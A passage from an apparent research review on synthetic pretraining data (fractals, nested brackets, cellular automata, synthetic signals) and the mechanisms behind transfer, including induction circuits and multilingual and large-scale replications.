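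The 1.2% accuracy at small Δ is close to guessing among 100 categories, so the pretraining had damaged the network too badly for fine-tuning to repair. The copies were probably so similar that their labels were effectively random.

Pretraining on variations of a single noise image failed just as badly on CIFAR-100, and Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the image must contain a structured object. But contrastive learning had worked well with noise. In the failed test, the network had to detect tiny changes in the noise's mean or spread, which may be too hard to learn. The object doesn't have to be a fractal. Nakamura and colleagues also reduced single photographs to outlines and used stretched, rotated or shifted versions as categories, which gave an average of 81.9%.

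Nakamura and colleagues ask whether pretraining might be only a better initialization of the weights. Their successes fit that idea, because it's hard to see what a model could learn about cats or cars from one fractal. But the failures show that not all early training is enough.

The difference in testing may explain why thousands of programs helped in one study and one fractal was enough in the other. Linear evaluation uses only the features the network learned from the pretraining images, while fine-tuning lets it learn missing features from photographs. In the shader study, the differences between sources became small after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

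### Where artificial images stand now

Recent results after fine-tuning remain strong. *MoireDB* (2025) calls VisualAtom, a collection of wavy concentric outlines, the most effective formula-generated dataset of its time. *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that VisualAtom performed nearly as well as real images with a dataset 14 times smaller. *FDIF* (2026), which applies formula-generated pretraining to three-dimensional medical scans, cites 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet-1k after pretraining on 21,000 categories of fractals.

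Results are less favorable outside classification. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) reports that synthetic datasets still do significantly worse than real ones, particularly for generating images. *FDSML* (Otake, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) adds that networks trained to classify fractals can be sensitive to blur, do poorly at finding similar images, and sometimes do worse than networks trained from scratch.

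Otake and colleagues blame the classification task, which treats two fractals as either the same or different even though their parameters vary continuously. In their method, the network receives a fractal *a* and two others. Whichever has parameters closer to those of *a* becomes the positive example *p*, and the other becomes the negative example *n*. With *z* for the network's vectors and α for a fixed margin, the loss is

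$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert z_a - z_p \rVert - \lVert z_a - z_n \rVert + \alpha\big),$$

so it reaches zero once *p* is closer to *a* than *n* is by at least the margin.

Parameter distance is a crude guide to visual similarity. It agreed with a direct comparison of shapes 80.6% of the time for fractals from the same category, but only 47.2% of the time, no better than chance, for fractals from anywhere in the dataset. Otake and colleagues therefore use categories to limit which fractals the network compares. With this method and a more varied set of fractals, the top search result was correct for 78.4% of car photographs, up from 56.2%, and for 74.0% of product photographs, up from 65.6%. Some of the earlier weakness thus came from how researchers chose and used fractals, rather than from fractals themselves.

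### Bracket strings in a Vision Transformer

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained Vision Transformers on strings of nested brackets instead of images. The strings had 64 bracket types and were the same kind of language that Hu and colleagues had used before training on English text.

A bracket has no pixels, so it can't pass through the patch embedding. The procedure works around this in three steps:

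1. A lookup table replaces the patch embedding and gives each of the 128 symbols a fixed random vector. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches fills 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so a string of 196 symbols fits in its place.
2. The program hides half of the closing brackets, and the network learns to predict them. Only the attention and MLP layers change.
3. The researchers discard the lookup table and the output layer, attach a new patch embedding, and train all the weights on photographs.

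The first phase used 3.8 million strings, equal to 1% of the image examples in the ImageNet-1k training. As comparisons, Shinnick and colleagues used the same number of fractal images, and "mimetic" initialization, which uses no data and sets the attention weights to imitate patterns in trained networks. These are the accuracies after training on photographs:

| First phase | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Average change on six datasets |
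|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 68.5 | 60.5 | – |
| Nested brackets | 79.2 | 72.0 | 66.5 | +3.4 |
| Fractals | 78.1 | 64.6 | 58.6 | −1.3 |
| Mimetic initialization | 78.7 | 70.7 | 65.4 | +2.7 |

A network trained on brackets first could match the ImageNet-1k baseline using 28% fewer image examples. Some of the benefit remained after the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet-1k networks on five smaller datasets. Networks that had started with brackets scored 0.9 points higher on average than those that had started from random weights.

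To treat fractals and brackets alike, Shinnick and colleagues reset the patch embedding after training on either one, which discarded what the network had learned about pixels from fractals. Keeping the embedding changed the average effect of fractals on the five smaller datasets from −1.7 points to +1.0, still well below the +3.7 from brackets. The fractal phase was also very short. With full fractal pretraining, Nakamura and colleagues report a gain of more than 17 points on CIFAR-100, several times what brackets gave here. So brackets are the better brief warm-up, but these results don't show that they can replace artificial images.

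Mimetic initialization gave four fifths of the average gain from pretraining on bracket strings without using any data, which suggests that much of the benefit could come from a better starting point. Shuffling the symbols within each string lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 67.2%, below the baseline, so the strings' structure mattered too. The useful changes were mostly in the late layers, whereas pretraining on images usually helps most in the early ones.

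#### Hierarchy or a suitable task

Shinnick and colleagues attribute the gain to hierarchy. On CIFAR-100, pretraining on crossing brackets gave 70.1% accuracy, less than nested brackets, and pretraining on strings followed by their own copy gave 66.4%. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A hidden bracket in a crossing string can have several valid answers, but training counts only one as correct, so the network gets a less consistent signal. In the copying task, all strings have the same length, so the answer is always the same number of positions back, as in the repetition corpus that helped GPT-2 much less than brackets did.

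#### What brackets imply about visual likeness

A bracket string has no colors, edges or two-dimensional layout, so likeness to photographs can't explain this gain. Likeness could still explain much of the transfer from artificial images. Shinnick and colleagues trained all the weights on photographs after the brackets, so the network could learn its visual features from the photographs. In the linear evaluations of noise and dead leaves, the features had to come from the artificial images, and natural image statistics made a large difference. Pretraining data can therefore prepare a network to learn from photographs without giving it usable visual features.

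### Neural recordings and other signals

Whether a statistical property matters may also depend on what the model does to its input. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape*, tested this on recordings of signals over time, such as the activity of many neurons. They describe a source by three properties:

- **Structure** is the average strength of the correlation between pairs of signals, ignoring its sign.
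- **Dimensionality** is the effective number of independent patterns, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If four signals form two identical pairs that are unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the dimensionality is 16/8 = 2.
- **Distribution shape** describes the values of each signal on its own, such as how common extreme values are and how far peaks rise above the noise.

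Their generator starts with a few independent random signals and builds each later signal as a noisy mixture of earlier ones. A separate step can then change the distribution of values.

The first experiments used PatchTST, a Transformer for time series that rescales every stretch of input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On 22 classification datasets, the best synthetic data had four independent sources and improved accuracy by about 4% over no pretraining. Pretraining on data with many more sources was no better than no pretraining. With equal amounts of data, synthetic signals did about as well as real economic series, which barely helped.

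The second model, POYO+, works on calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. The recordings are mostly flat, with rare large peaks, and POYO+ doesn't rescale them. Its task was to identify which of eight orientations of moving stripes an animal was viewing, where guessing gives 12.5%:

| Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| 77 real recording sessions | 38.6 |
| Synthetic, with the distribution of calcium recordings | 40.7 |
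| Synthetic, with a normal distribution | 35.3 |
| 19 real sessions | 23.9 |
| 19 real sessions and synthetic calcium-like data | 34.3 |
| 19 real sessions and synthetic normal data | 22.0 |

Synthetic data with the right distribution could thus substitute for real recordings, although the difference between 40.7% and 38.6% isn't statistically significant. The wrong distribution did the most harm when combined with a few real sessions. On its own, it gave unreliable results, with two of three seeds matching the calcium-like data.

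These two models differ in architecture, data and task, so Bae and Cha also ran a comparison in PatchTST that changed only the rescaling. They stretched the values of one synthetic corpus to make extreme values more common, without changing their order in time. This had no measurable effect on transfer with the usual rescaling, but with a single scale for the whole corpus, accuracy fell as extreme values became more common, and the spread between versions was 5.3 times as large.

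The result isn't true by definition, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change the shape of a distribution. The rescaled model still received values that were just as extreme relative to the rest, but it transferred equally well.

However, using a single scale also exposes the model to differences in overall size between stretches of input, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the distribution's shape. When Bae and Cha repeated the test, the spread grew 2.9-fold with real economic series but only twofold with another synthetic source, which is close to the variation between seeds. The calcium experiments also leave the role of structure open, because giving the signals realistic peaks and noise reduced the correlation between them from 0.89 to about 0.05.

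## Which weights carry the benefit

Comparing pretraining datasets shows which data help, but not whether the network learns a mechanism it can reuse or only ends up with weights that are easier to train from. To find out, researchers alter the pretrained weights and measure how much of the benefit remains.

Grafting copies one part of the pretrained network, such as its attention layers or a few heads, into an otherwise random network. If that network still shows the gain, the copied part is sufficient for it. Re-drawing replaces one part with new random weights and keeps the rest, so if the gain disappears, the replaced part was necessary. Shuffling the weights within each layer preserves only their sizes. Researchers usually prune after the second phase, switching off some heads to see whether those that mattered for the source still matter for the target.

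### Weights that are easier to train from

If pretraining mainly adjusts the size of the weights, random weights of the right size should work nearly as well. Wu, Li and Liang tested random weights that matched only the mean and standard deviation of each pretrained weight matrix. These kept about 60% of the benefit of pretraining on Set, closing 39% of the gap to standard pretraining instead of 65%. In the two tasks they examined most closely, matching only the scale of each matrix did about as well, but using a single scale for the whole network mostly didn't help. The benefit apparently depends on how large the matrices are relative to each other.

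The learned values in the layer norm before each attention layer were especially important. The layer norm rescales the incoming vectors and multiplies them by these values, which start at 1 in T5. After synthetic pretraining, most had dropped below 0.4. Wu, Li and Liang therefore set them all to 0.2 in a randomly initialized network and changed nothing else. Scores rose from 18.9 to 28.2 on news summaries, from 38.6 to 56.4 on turning requests into commands, and from 16.0 to 28.2 on questions about a passage.

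So some of the apparent benefit of synthetic data came from correcting T5's default settings, which changing one number can also do. But full Set pretraining scored 71.7 on the commands and 48.3 on the questions, and lowering that number barely affected code translation or chemistry. Wu, Li and Liang point out that the remaining gap doesn't prove that a mechanism transfers either, because a better choice of initial weights might close it.

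#### Training on random labels

Weights can also pick up useful statistics from data whose labels follow no rule. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on 20,000 photographs with random labels, then on 25,000 different photographs. The classifier learned the second set faster than one starting from random weights, whether the second set's labels were real or random. It was still faster when they rescaled the pretrained weights to the overall size they had before training.

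Their explanation concerns the directions in which the data vary. Neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, so small image patches vary a lot in some directions (the whole patch getting lighter or darker) and little in others. Along each of these principal directions, the patches have variance σ² and the first layer's weights have variance τ². Maennel and colleagues proved that for normally distributed inputs centered on zero, training on random labels gives the weights the same principal directions as the data. The proof relies on symmetry, because the inputs, initial weights and random labels favor no other directions. With the directions fixed, the covariance of the weights depends only on a function τ = *f*(σ). In one synthetic experiment, *f* first rose and then fell as σ increased, so the weights varied most along directions where the data had intermediate variance.

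This lies between the two views because the network has learned something about its inputs, but what it learned is a statistic of its weights, not a procedure. The effect also requires source and target inputs to have similar statistics, and here both sets of photographs came from CIFAR-10. It might partly explain why pretraining on noise with the spectrum of photographs helps, but not why pretraining on brackets helps with English after researchers replace the embeddings.

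The benefit was also limited to speed, as final accuracy on real labels was lower than without the first phase. With a different initialization scale and number of random classes, the second phase became slower. Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to later layers, which specialize in the random labels and leave more units permanently inactive.

#### Imitating trained weights

Mimetic initialization, which imitates trained attention layers without using any data, had worked almost as well as pretraining on brackets in Vision Transformers. Lee and colleagues tried a version based on simple statistics of the weights in their language models, but pretraining on cellular automata did better. This result counts against their version, but a more detailed imitation might still match the benefit of real data.

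### Shuffled weights and separate layers

Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights of their best small networks before fine-tuning them on four tests. The accuracies were:

| Test | Random start | Pretrained | Pretrained, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 |

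For recall and addition, almost all of the gain depended on the arrangement of the weights. Sorting kept about 70% of its gain without that arrangement, so most of its benefit came from the sizes of the weights. The results for reversed addition varied too much between seeds to interpret.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that rescaling can't explain the benefits of procedural data, but none of these tests involves natural language. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that language modeling, like sorting, was relatively robust to shuffling. Weight sizes may therefore account for part of the gain in language modeling, the target that matters most here.

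Both papers also added random noise to the weights, which usually reduced the benefit. But the strongest noise lowered the sorting score to 37.9%, far below the score from a random start. Noise therefore does harm beyond removing the benefit, so this test is a poor measure of how much the original pattern contributed.

The benefit of pretraining depends on where attention heads attend as well as how sharp they are, meaning how narrowly each one concentrates on a few positions. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring the three sharpest of eight heads preserved the benefit, while transferring the three least sharp did not. But when they forced three heads in an unpretrained network to be just as sharp, recall remained much worse than with pretrained heads.

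#### Attention or MLP layers

Transferring one type of layer at a time shows roughly where the benefit lies. These are the recall accuracies for some of Jiang and colleagues' sources, compared with 11.3% for a random start. In Stack, the network reads instructions to add and remove items and must list what remains.

| Source | All layers | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
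| Reverse | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Set | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| 4-Dyck | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

For the first four sources, the attention layers carried all of the benefit, and the other layers reduced performance. For nested brackets, neither type of layer helped by itself, but the complete network reached 98.3%. A mechanism that spans both types of layer would produce this pattern.

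Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention layers from a network trained on Set with MLP layers from one trained on a cellular automaton. The combination scored well on all four tests, which they interpret as evidence that pretraining creates modular structures. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Set attention layers alone scored 88.9% on recall, 81.1% on addition and 98.1% on sorting. The automaton's layers made a large difference only on reversed addition, raising the score from 54.4% to 82.9%, and random initialization scored 76.4% on that test, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

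With realistic targets, results differ on which layers carry the benefit. Jiang and colleagues found that MLP layers mattered most for natural language. When they transferred only those layers, the model needed 42% of the usual web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% when they transferred everything. Attention layers mattered most for Java without comments, and both types helped with documented code and informal mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that re-initializing the attention layers hurt most on both web text and code, and that keeping the MLP layers from the automaton phase hurt performance on web text.

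The source data may explain the disagreement, since Jiang and colleagues used tasks such as Set and Sort instead of automata. But "attention" and "MLP" are also broad categories, each containing millions of weights with different functions.

#### Heads that stay in use

Hu and colleagues trained a model on crossing brackets, then searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on web text and switched off the other half, replacing each of those heads' output with its average. The model predicted text better with the bracket heads than with a random half, and it did poorly with only the non-bracket heads. It did not predict text as well with the bracket heads alone as with all its heads, so its English predictions also relied on heads outside the set.

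This is evidence of reuse, but it doesn't identify what the heads compute. A head that developed large weights early might remain influential regardless of what it learned first. Pruning a model first trained on unhelpful data, such as random strings, would show how much of the effect is specific to brackets.

Lee and colleagues gave their models random sequences that repeat once and counted the attention heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many such heads as untrained models. They conclude that training on automata installs a useful mechanism and doesn't merely warm up the weights. However, they didn't test whether removing these heads eliminates the gain on text.

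### Following an induction circuit through *a b c a b*

Fittschen and colleagues did carry out that kind of test, in November 2026. They trained 12-layer models with 127 million weights on one of five sources, reset everything tied to the vocabulary, and continued on English. The gains early in the second phase were very large. After 10 million words of English, the best model for each source had lowered perplexity by:

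| First phase | Improvement in perplexity |
|---|---|
| English | 45% |
| Turkish | 37% |
| German | 35% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 20% |
| Crossing brackets (Shuffle Dyck) | 11% |

For English, this is an 11% reduction in loss. Turkish gave most of the same benefit, so knowledge of English can explain little of it. The researchers suspected that the benefit came from an induction circuit, which works regardless of what the tokens mean.

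An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can access. The better they match, the more attention that position receives. In these models, the circuit processes *a b c a b* as follows:

1. In the first layer, several heads copy each token's identity into a particular part of its vector. The MLP in that layer adds a constant, which is the same at every position.
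2. A previous-token head uses the constant to attend one position back, whatever the tokens are. At *c*, it records that the previous token was *b*.
3. At the final *b*, an induction head in a later layer finds that record and copies the identity of *c* to the output.

The constant in step 1 is needed because of how these models represent position. They split each query and key into 32 pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If the query and key are otherwise constant, their match depends only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

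$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Here θ is the speed at which a pair turns, and the model can learn the pair's strength *A* and offset φ. Setting φ equal to θ turns a term into *A* cos(θ(Δ − 1)), which is largest when the distance Δ is one. For a pair that turns one radian per position, the cosine is 1 at a distance of one, 0.54 at zero and two, and −0.42 at three. Slowly turning pairs hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract a nearly constant amount, leaving only the previous token with a positive score.

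Fittschen and colleagues confirmed the role of the constant in a model trained on English. When they zeroed the output of the first MLP, one previous-token head's attention to its target fell from 0.99 to 0.03. It was 1.00 when they instead replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant.

#### The lead and the circuit appear together

The models that started with natural language or part-of-speech tags had induction heads before the baseline did. Over a run of 100 million words, their lead was greatest, about 30% for English and 17% for tags, while only they had these heads. The lead shrank as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words.

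The second phase also reused the original heads. When the researchers trained the same English-pretrained body three times with different seeds, the induction heads were in nearly the same places each time. The locations did not overlap when they repeated this with a single randomly initialized body.

The model trained on crossing brackets, by contrast, had no induction heads after the first phase and formed them no earlier than the baseline. Its lead peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads. The heads that Hu and colleagues found to be important for both brackets and English were therefore probably doing something other than induction, although their model had a different architecture.

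### Moving the circuit between networks

A shared timeline could be a coincidence, so Fittschen and colleagues moved parts of the circuit. They grafted parts of the English-pretrained model into a random one, and re-drew the same parts in the original. The table shows how much of the full gain remained after 30 million words of English:

| Part | Grafted | Re-drawn |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
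| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six of these heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

Grafting the complete circuit gave 79% of the gain with under 8% of the model's weights. Re-drawing the circuit's weights at random left 6% of the gain, even though the rest of the pretrained body was intact. The circuit's heads added 65 points to what the first layer achieved alone, while randomly chosen heads from the same layers added 23.

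The re-drawing results depend heavily on the first layer. Re-drawing that layer removed 70% of the gain, but re-drawing all six heads removed only 41%, perhaps because a model can rebuild the heads quickly when the first layer is in place. The graft also included the whole first layer, with 12 heads and an MLP, so it may have transferred something besides the circuit.

#### Building the circuit by hand

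Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit into a randomly initialized model themselves to rule out hidden knowledge of language. They measured a few properties of the English-pretrained model, such as how strongly its MLP produces the constant, but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the four artificial induction heads placed between 74% and 81% of their attention on the correct token in repeated random sequences.

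After 30 million words, the hand-built model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English-pretrained model and 88.4 for the baseline. That is 102% of the gain from pretraining, which is no different from 100% given the variation between seeds. The artificial circuit did better than the graft, which suggests that the fifth of the gain the graft missed didn't require knowledge from the rest of the pretrained model.

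A hand-built circuit is also an initialization, so the "mechanism" and "better starting weights" explanations overlap, but these starting weights help because of what they compute. The researchers kept the weights at the scale of an ordinary random start, so a change in scale like the one Wu, Li and Liang studied can't explain the benefit.

This is the strongest evidence in this literature that a mechanism transfers, but it comes from one architecture, one source and one training length, with perplexity as the only measure. The previous-token heads rely on rotating queries and keys, so models that represent position differently would need another way to build the circuit.

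### A lead that fades

The advantage of starting with the circuit lasts only until the baseline learns it. The perplexities for models that had 100 million words in the first phase were:

| English words in the second phase | Baseline | English first | Crossing brackets first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 | 242.6 |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 | 82.9 |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
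| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

The lead from English shrank from 45% to under 1%, which is within the noise. Brackets kept a 3% lead and were ahead of English in every seed at 300 million words. German and Turkish did worse than English. Models with 100 million words of either were about 4% behind the baseline after 100 million words of English.

The sources would therefore have ranked differently at 10 million words than at 300 million. This could explain some of the conflicting rankings in earlier studies, which trained for very different lengths of time. However, the reversal comes from a single bracket-trained model, used with three seeds. Models with shorter bracket phases had perplexities between 33.0 and 33.5 at 300 million words, no better than models with 10 million or more words of English. Even the longest runs used only about three tokens per weight.

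Very short first phases hurt later performance. Models that started with one million words of English, German or Turkish were 24% to 51% worse than the baseline after 10 or 30 million words of English, and still behind after 100 million. Fittschen and colleagues don't know why. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost any early training puts the weights in better condition.

The induction circuit explains the head start from natural language better than the more surprising gains from brackets. A model keeps something other than this circuit from Shuffle Dyck, and Fittschen and colleagues didn't investigate what it is. The circuit is more likely to explain the gain from automata, given how many induction heads Lee and colleagues counted. But if those heads were the whole explanation, the gain should have disappeared once the baseline formed its own, and they report that it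 lasted through 98 billion tokens. Either automata provide something else as well, or the baseline had a lasting disadvantage.

### Data that produce induction heads

If a circuit carries some of the benefit, useful source data should make that circuit form. The best-known work on this concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Researchers often attribute this ability to induction heads. Chan and colleagues (2022) linked in-context learning to three properties of the training data: items come in bursts, so one that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon; item frequencies are Zipfian; and the meanings of items change with context, so a model can't rely on a fixed association. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) have since studied which data statistics predict the formation of induction heads.

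Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, propose a more general property. In their toy data, a hidden variable *z*₀ applies to the whole sequence, and each segment has its own hidden variable *z*₁ that depends on it. Some tokens depend on both, so the best possible prediction is

$$P(x_t \mid X_{<t}) = \sum_{z_0, z_1} P(x_t \mid z_0, z_1)\, P(z_1 \mid z_0, X_{<t})\, P(z_0 \mid X_{<t}),$$

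where *X*₍<*t*₎ stands for the tokens so far. The last factor is the model's estimate of *z*₀, for which it needs evidence from earlier segments. In a flat version of the data, the researchers removed *z*₀ but kept the surface statistics similar, so earlier segments became useless for prediction. Small Transformers trained on the first version developed attention to the token after an earlier match, while those trained on the flat version showed almost none.

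A larger experiment gave the same result. Models never formed induction heads when trained on text generated from a fixed table of which token follows which. Models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar formed them abruptly after about 6,000 steps, much like OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text.

Rohweder and colleagues credit hierarchy, but their grammar also gave every document its own set of common words, so words recur within a document, similar to the bursts that Chan and colleagues described. The theory shows that a good model must combine evidence from different parts of the context, but a model could do that without induction heads, which match one token and copy the next. The experiments are better evidence for a simpler condition than hierarchy, that each document has some property the model can infer only from earlier text in that document.

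This condition fits the other results reasonably well. Each of Lee's automata follows its own hidden rule, and models trained on them have many induction heads. In Shuffle Dyck, every string follows the same rule, and knowing what followed an earlier bracket is little help in predicting what will follow the next one of the same type. Induction would therefore barely help a model predict these strings, even though they are hierarchical in Hu and colleagues' sense. A direct test would be to give each bracket document its own recurring sequences of bracket types and check whether induction heads then form.

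## Replications, larger scale and equal compute

Most of the evidence for brackets and automata comes from English, one method of initializing the weights, and few repeated runs. Three groups retested the claims between August and October 2026. Riazhskykh and colleagues varied the language and the random seed, Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the model size and the amount of text, and Stern and colleagues varied the initialization and how compute was counted.

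### Six languages and three seeds

Riazhskykh and colleagues followed Hu and colleagues' recipe of 500 steps on brackets and then 10,000 steps (about 655 million tokens) on text. The text was in English, Dutch, Danish, Czech, Finnish or Albanian. Their models had 154, 308 or 481 million weights outside the embeddings and used the Llama 3 or Gemma 3 tokenizer. The brackets were nested or crossing, with 64 or 128 types. With three seeds for each combination, 432 runs started with brackets.

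They measured token efficiency and counted the bracket tokens as part of the cost. A model that never reached the baseline's final loss got a negative score, which depends on how early the baseline had passed the loss where that model ended up. For the smallest models, each language had eight setups (four kinds of brackets and two tokenizers):

| Language | Gain in all three seeds | Mixed | Loss in all three seeds |
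|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The English result replicates, although one of the seven consistent setups gained only 0.02% in one seed. The savings were smaller than the 31% that Hu and colleagues' figures imply for a model of similar size. They averaged 15% to 21% with the Llama tokenizer, depending on the brackets, and 3% to 11% with the Gemma tokenizer.

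Across all six languages, 15 of the 24 setups with the Llama tokenizer gave consistent gains, compared with 5 of 24 with the Gemma tokenizer. One possible reason is that the corpus writes each bracket as a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits. A sequence of 2,048 tokens then holds fewer brackets, and the network has to assemble each one from its digits. Only one combination, nested brackets with 128 types and the Llama tokenizer, helped in every seed for all six languages. Its average savings ranged from 13% for Czech to 30% for Danish.

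#### How much depends on the seed

Single runs ranged from a 33% loss to a 32% gain. The largest English models with the Gemma tokenizer show how unreliable one run can be:

| Seed | Nested, 64 types | Nested, 128 types | Crossing, 64 types | Crossing, 128 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +16% | +18% | +17% | +16% |
| Second | −17% | −19% | −22% | −22% |
| Third | −22% | +21% | −21% | −19% |

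A study that used only the first seed would have reported success for all four corpora, but all four failed with the second. The seed mattered more than the kind of brackets, probably because all four models in each row share one baseline. If that baseline trains badly, every corpus looks good. Sharing baselines also weakens the English result for the small models, because the seven consistent setups rest on only six baseline runs.

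These swings look dramatic because they are measured in token efficiency. According to Stern and colleagues, the 33% token saving in the original bracket experiment corresponds to a reduction in loss of about 0.6%. A difference of that size between two seeds is therefore enough to turn a large saving into a large deficit.

Riazhskykh and colleagues also looked for properties of the languages that might predict the gains. They measured over 20, including sentence length, vocabulary size, syntactic tree depth and the number of word forms. Only the smallest models with the Gemma tokenizer had significant correlations that held across seeds and bracket types. These models gained more in languages with longer sentences and less in languages with more word forms. With six languages and more than 20 properties, some correlations are likely to arise by chance, and the significant ones appeared in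 the setups with the fewest consistent gains.

All of these models were trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter. Riazhskykh and colleagues argue that longer training would be unlikely to change which model was ahead, because the loss curves were steady over the last 3,000 steps. But Fittschen and colleagues saw the ranking of their sources change between 10 million and 300 million words, so that assumption isn't safe.

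### Larger models and longer training

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts in models closer to those that developers train. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each, at least 12 times the text used in the earlier bracket experiments. Besides the web corpus C4, they used the training mixtures of three open model projects, Marin, SmolLM3 and OLMo3, which include up to 12% code and 3.4% mathematics. The first phase again lasted 500 steps, but with much larger batches, so it contained about a billion synthetic tokens.

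They scored the models on ten benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions, everyday reasoning and word prediction. These are the average changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Weights | Crossing brackets first | Held-out text first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

Brackets raised the average by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture. The exceptions were C4 at the smallest size and OLMo3 at the two larger sizes. Most combinations had only one run, but Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight model on Marin with three seeds and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains varied far less than the token savings in the six-language study, perhaps because large batches make training less noisy.

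They then trained 3-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens of C4 or Marin, and a 7-billion-weight model on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. Brackets improved the average score all 14 times they tested these models. The final gains were 1.6 points for the 3-billion-weight model on C4, 1.2 for the one on Marin and 1.0 for the 7-billion-weight model.

The claim that brackets save at least 21 billion tokens comes from the 3-billion-weight model on Marin. Trained on brackets first, it scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens of text, while the baseline scored 62.0% after 84 billion. The bracket phase took about a billion tokens, so the net saving is nearer 20 billion. On C4, the same comparison favored the baseline, 55.9% to 55.2%. The benefit of brackets lasted on both corpora, but only Marin showed a saving this large.

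#### Grammar and retrieval

Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of brackets partly to a bias toward the structure of human grammar. If that's right, scores on BLiMP, the test of grammatical judgment, should rise along with the benchmark scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across checkpoints. By this standard, 10 of the 12 benchmark gains were stable, but only one of the 12 changes in BLiMP was a stable gain.

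Even that gain, 4.1 points for the 1-billion-weight model on OLMo3, isn't good evidence for a grammatical bias. Held-out text gave the same model a gain of 3.7 points. The baseline was probably a poor run, since it scored 74.3%, three points below the smaller model trained on the same mixture.

Their alternative is the retrieval account, in which brackets train the model to look back for the ones that are still open. Two results fit it:

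- **Loss on the verbatim retrieval test, which repeats a list of nouns, fell in all 12 combinations.** Seven of these reductions were stable. Held-out text lowered the loss in eight combinations, with three stable reductions.
- **The gains were largest where earlier text matters.** LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, improved by 1.2 to 1.8 points on average at each size. HellaSwag and ReCoRD, whose answers depend on the preceding passage, improved in every combination.

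#### Weak points of the retrieval account

The noun-list score is an indirect measure of retrieval because Yamaguchi and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, averaged the loss over the whole passage, including the first list and the surrounding sentences. A model that was better at predicting English but no better at retrieval would also get a lower score. Reporting the loss on the second list alone would have avoided this.

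The size of the retrieval gain also doesn't correspond to the size of the benchmark gain. In the three-seed experiment on Marin, noun-list loss fell by 0.073 and 0.040 in two seeds and rose by 0.014 in the third, yet the benchmark gain was almost the same in all three. On C4, the largest benchmark gain of the long run came at 100 billion tokens, when noun-list loss was slightly worse than the baseline's. These differences are small and noisy, so they don't refute the account, but they are a reason to doubt that noun-list loss measures the cause.

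The gain on PIQA is also hard to explain. PIQA asks short questions about practical uses of objects, with no earlier passage to search, but brackets raised scores by 1.3 to 2.3 points in the three Marin seeds. Better retrieval might still help indirectly on benchmarks that don't require it, if a model that uses context well learns more from each document during training.

A comparison of source tasks in the 3-billion-weight models gave the following changes, averaged over the four mixtures:

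| First phase | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Noun-list loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| MP-STRUCT CORE | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Set (delete duplicates) | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

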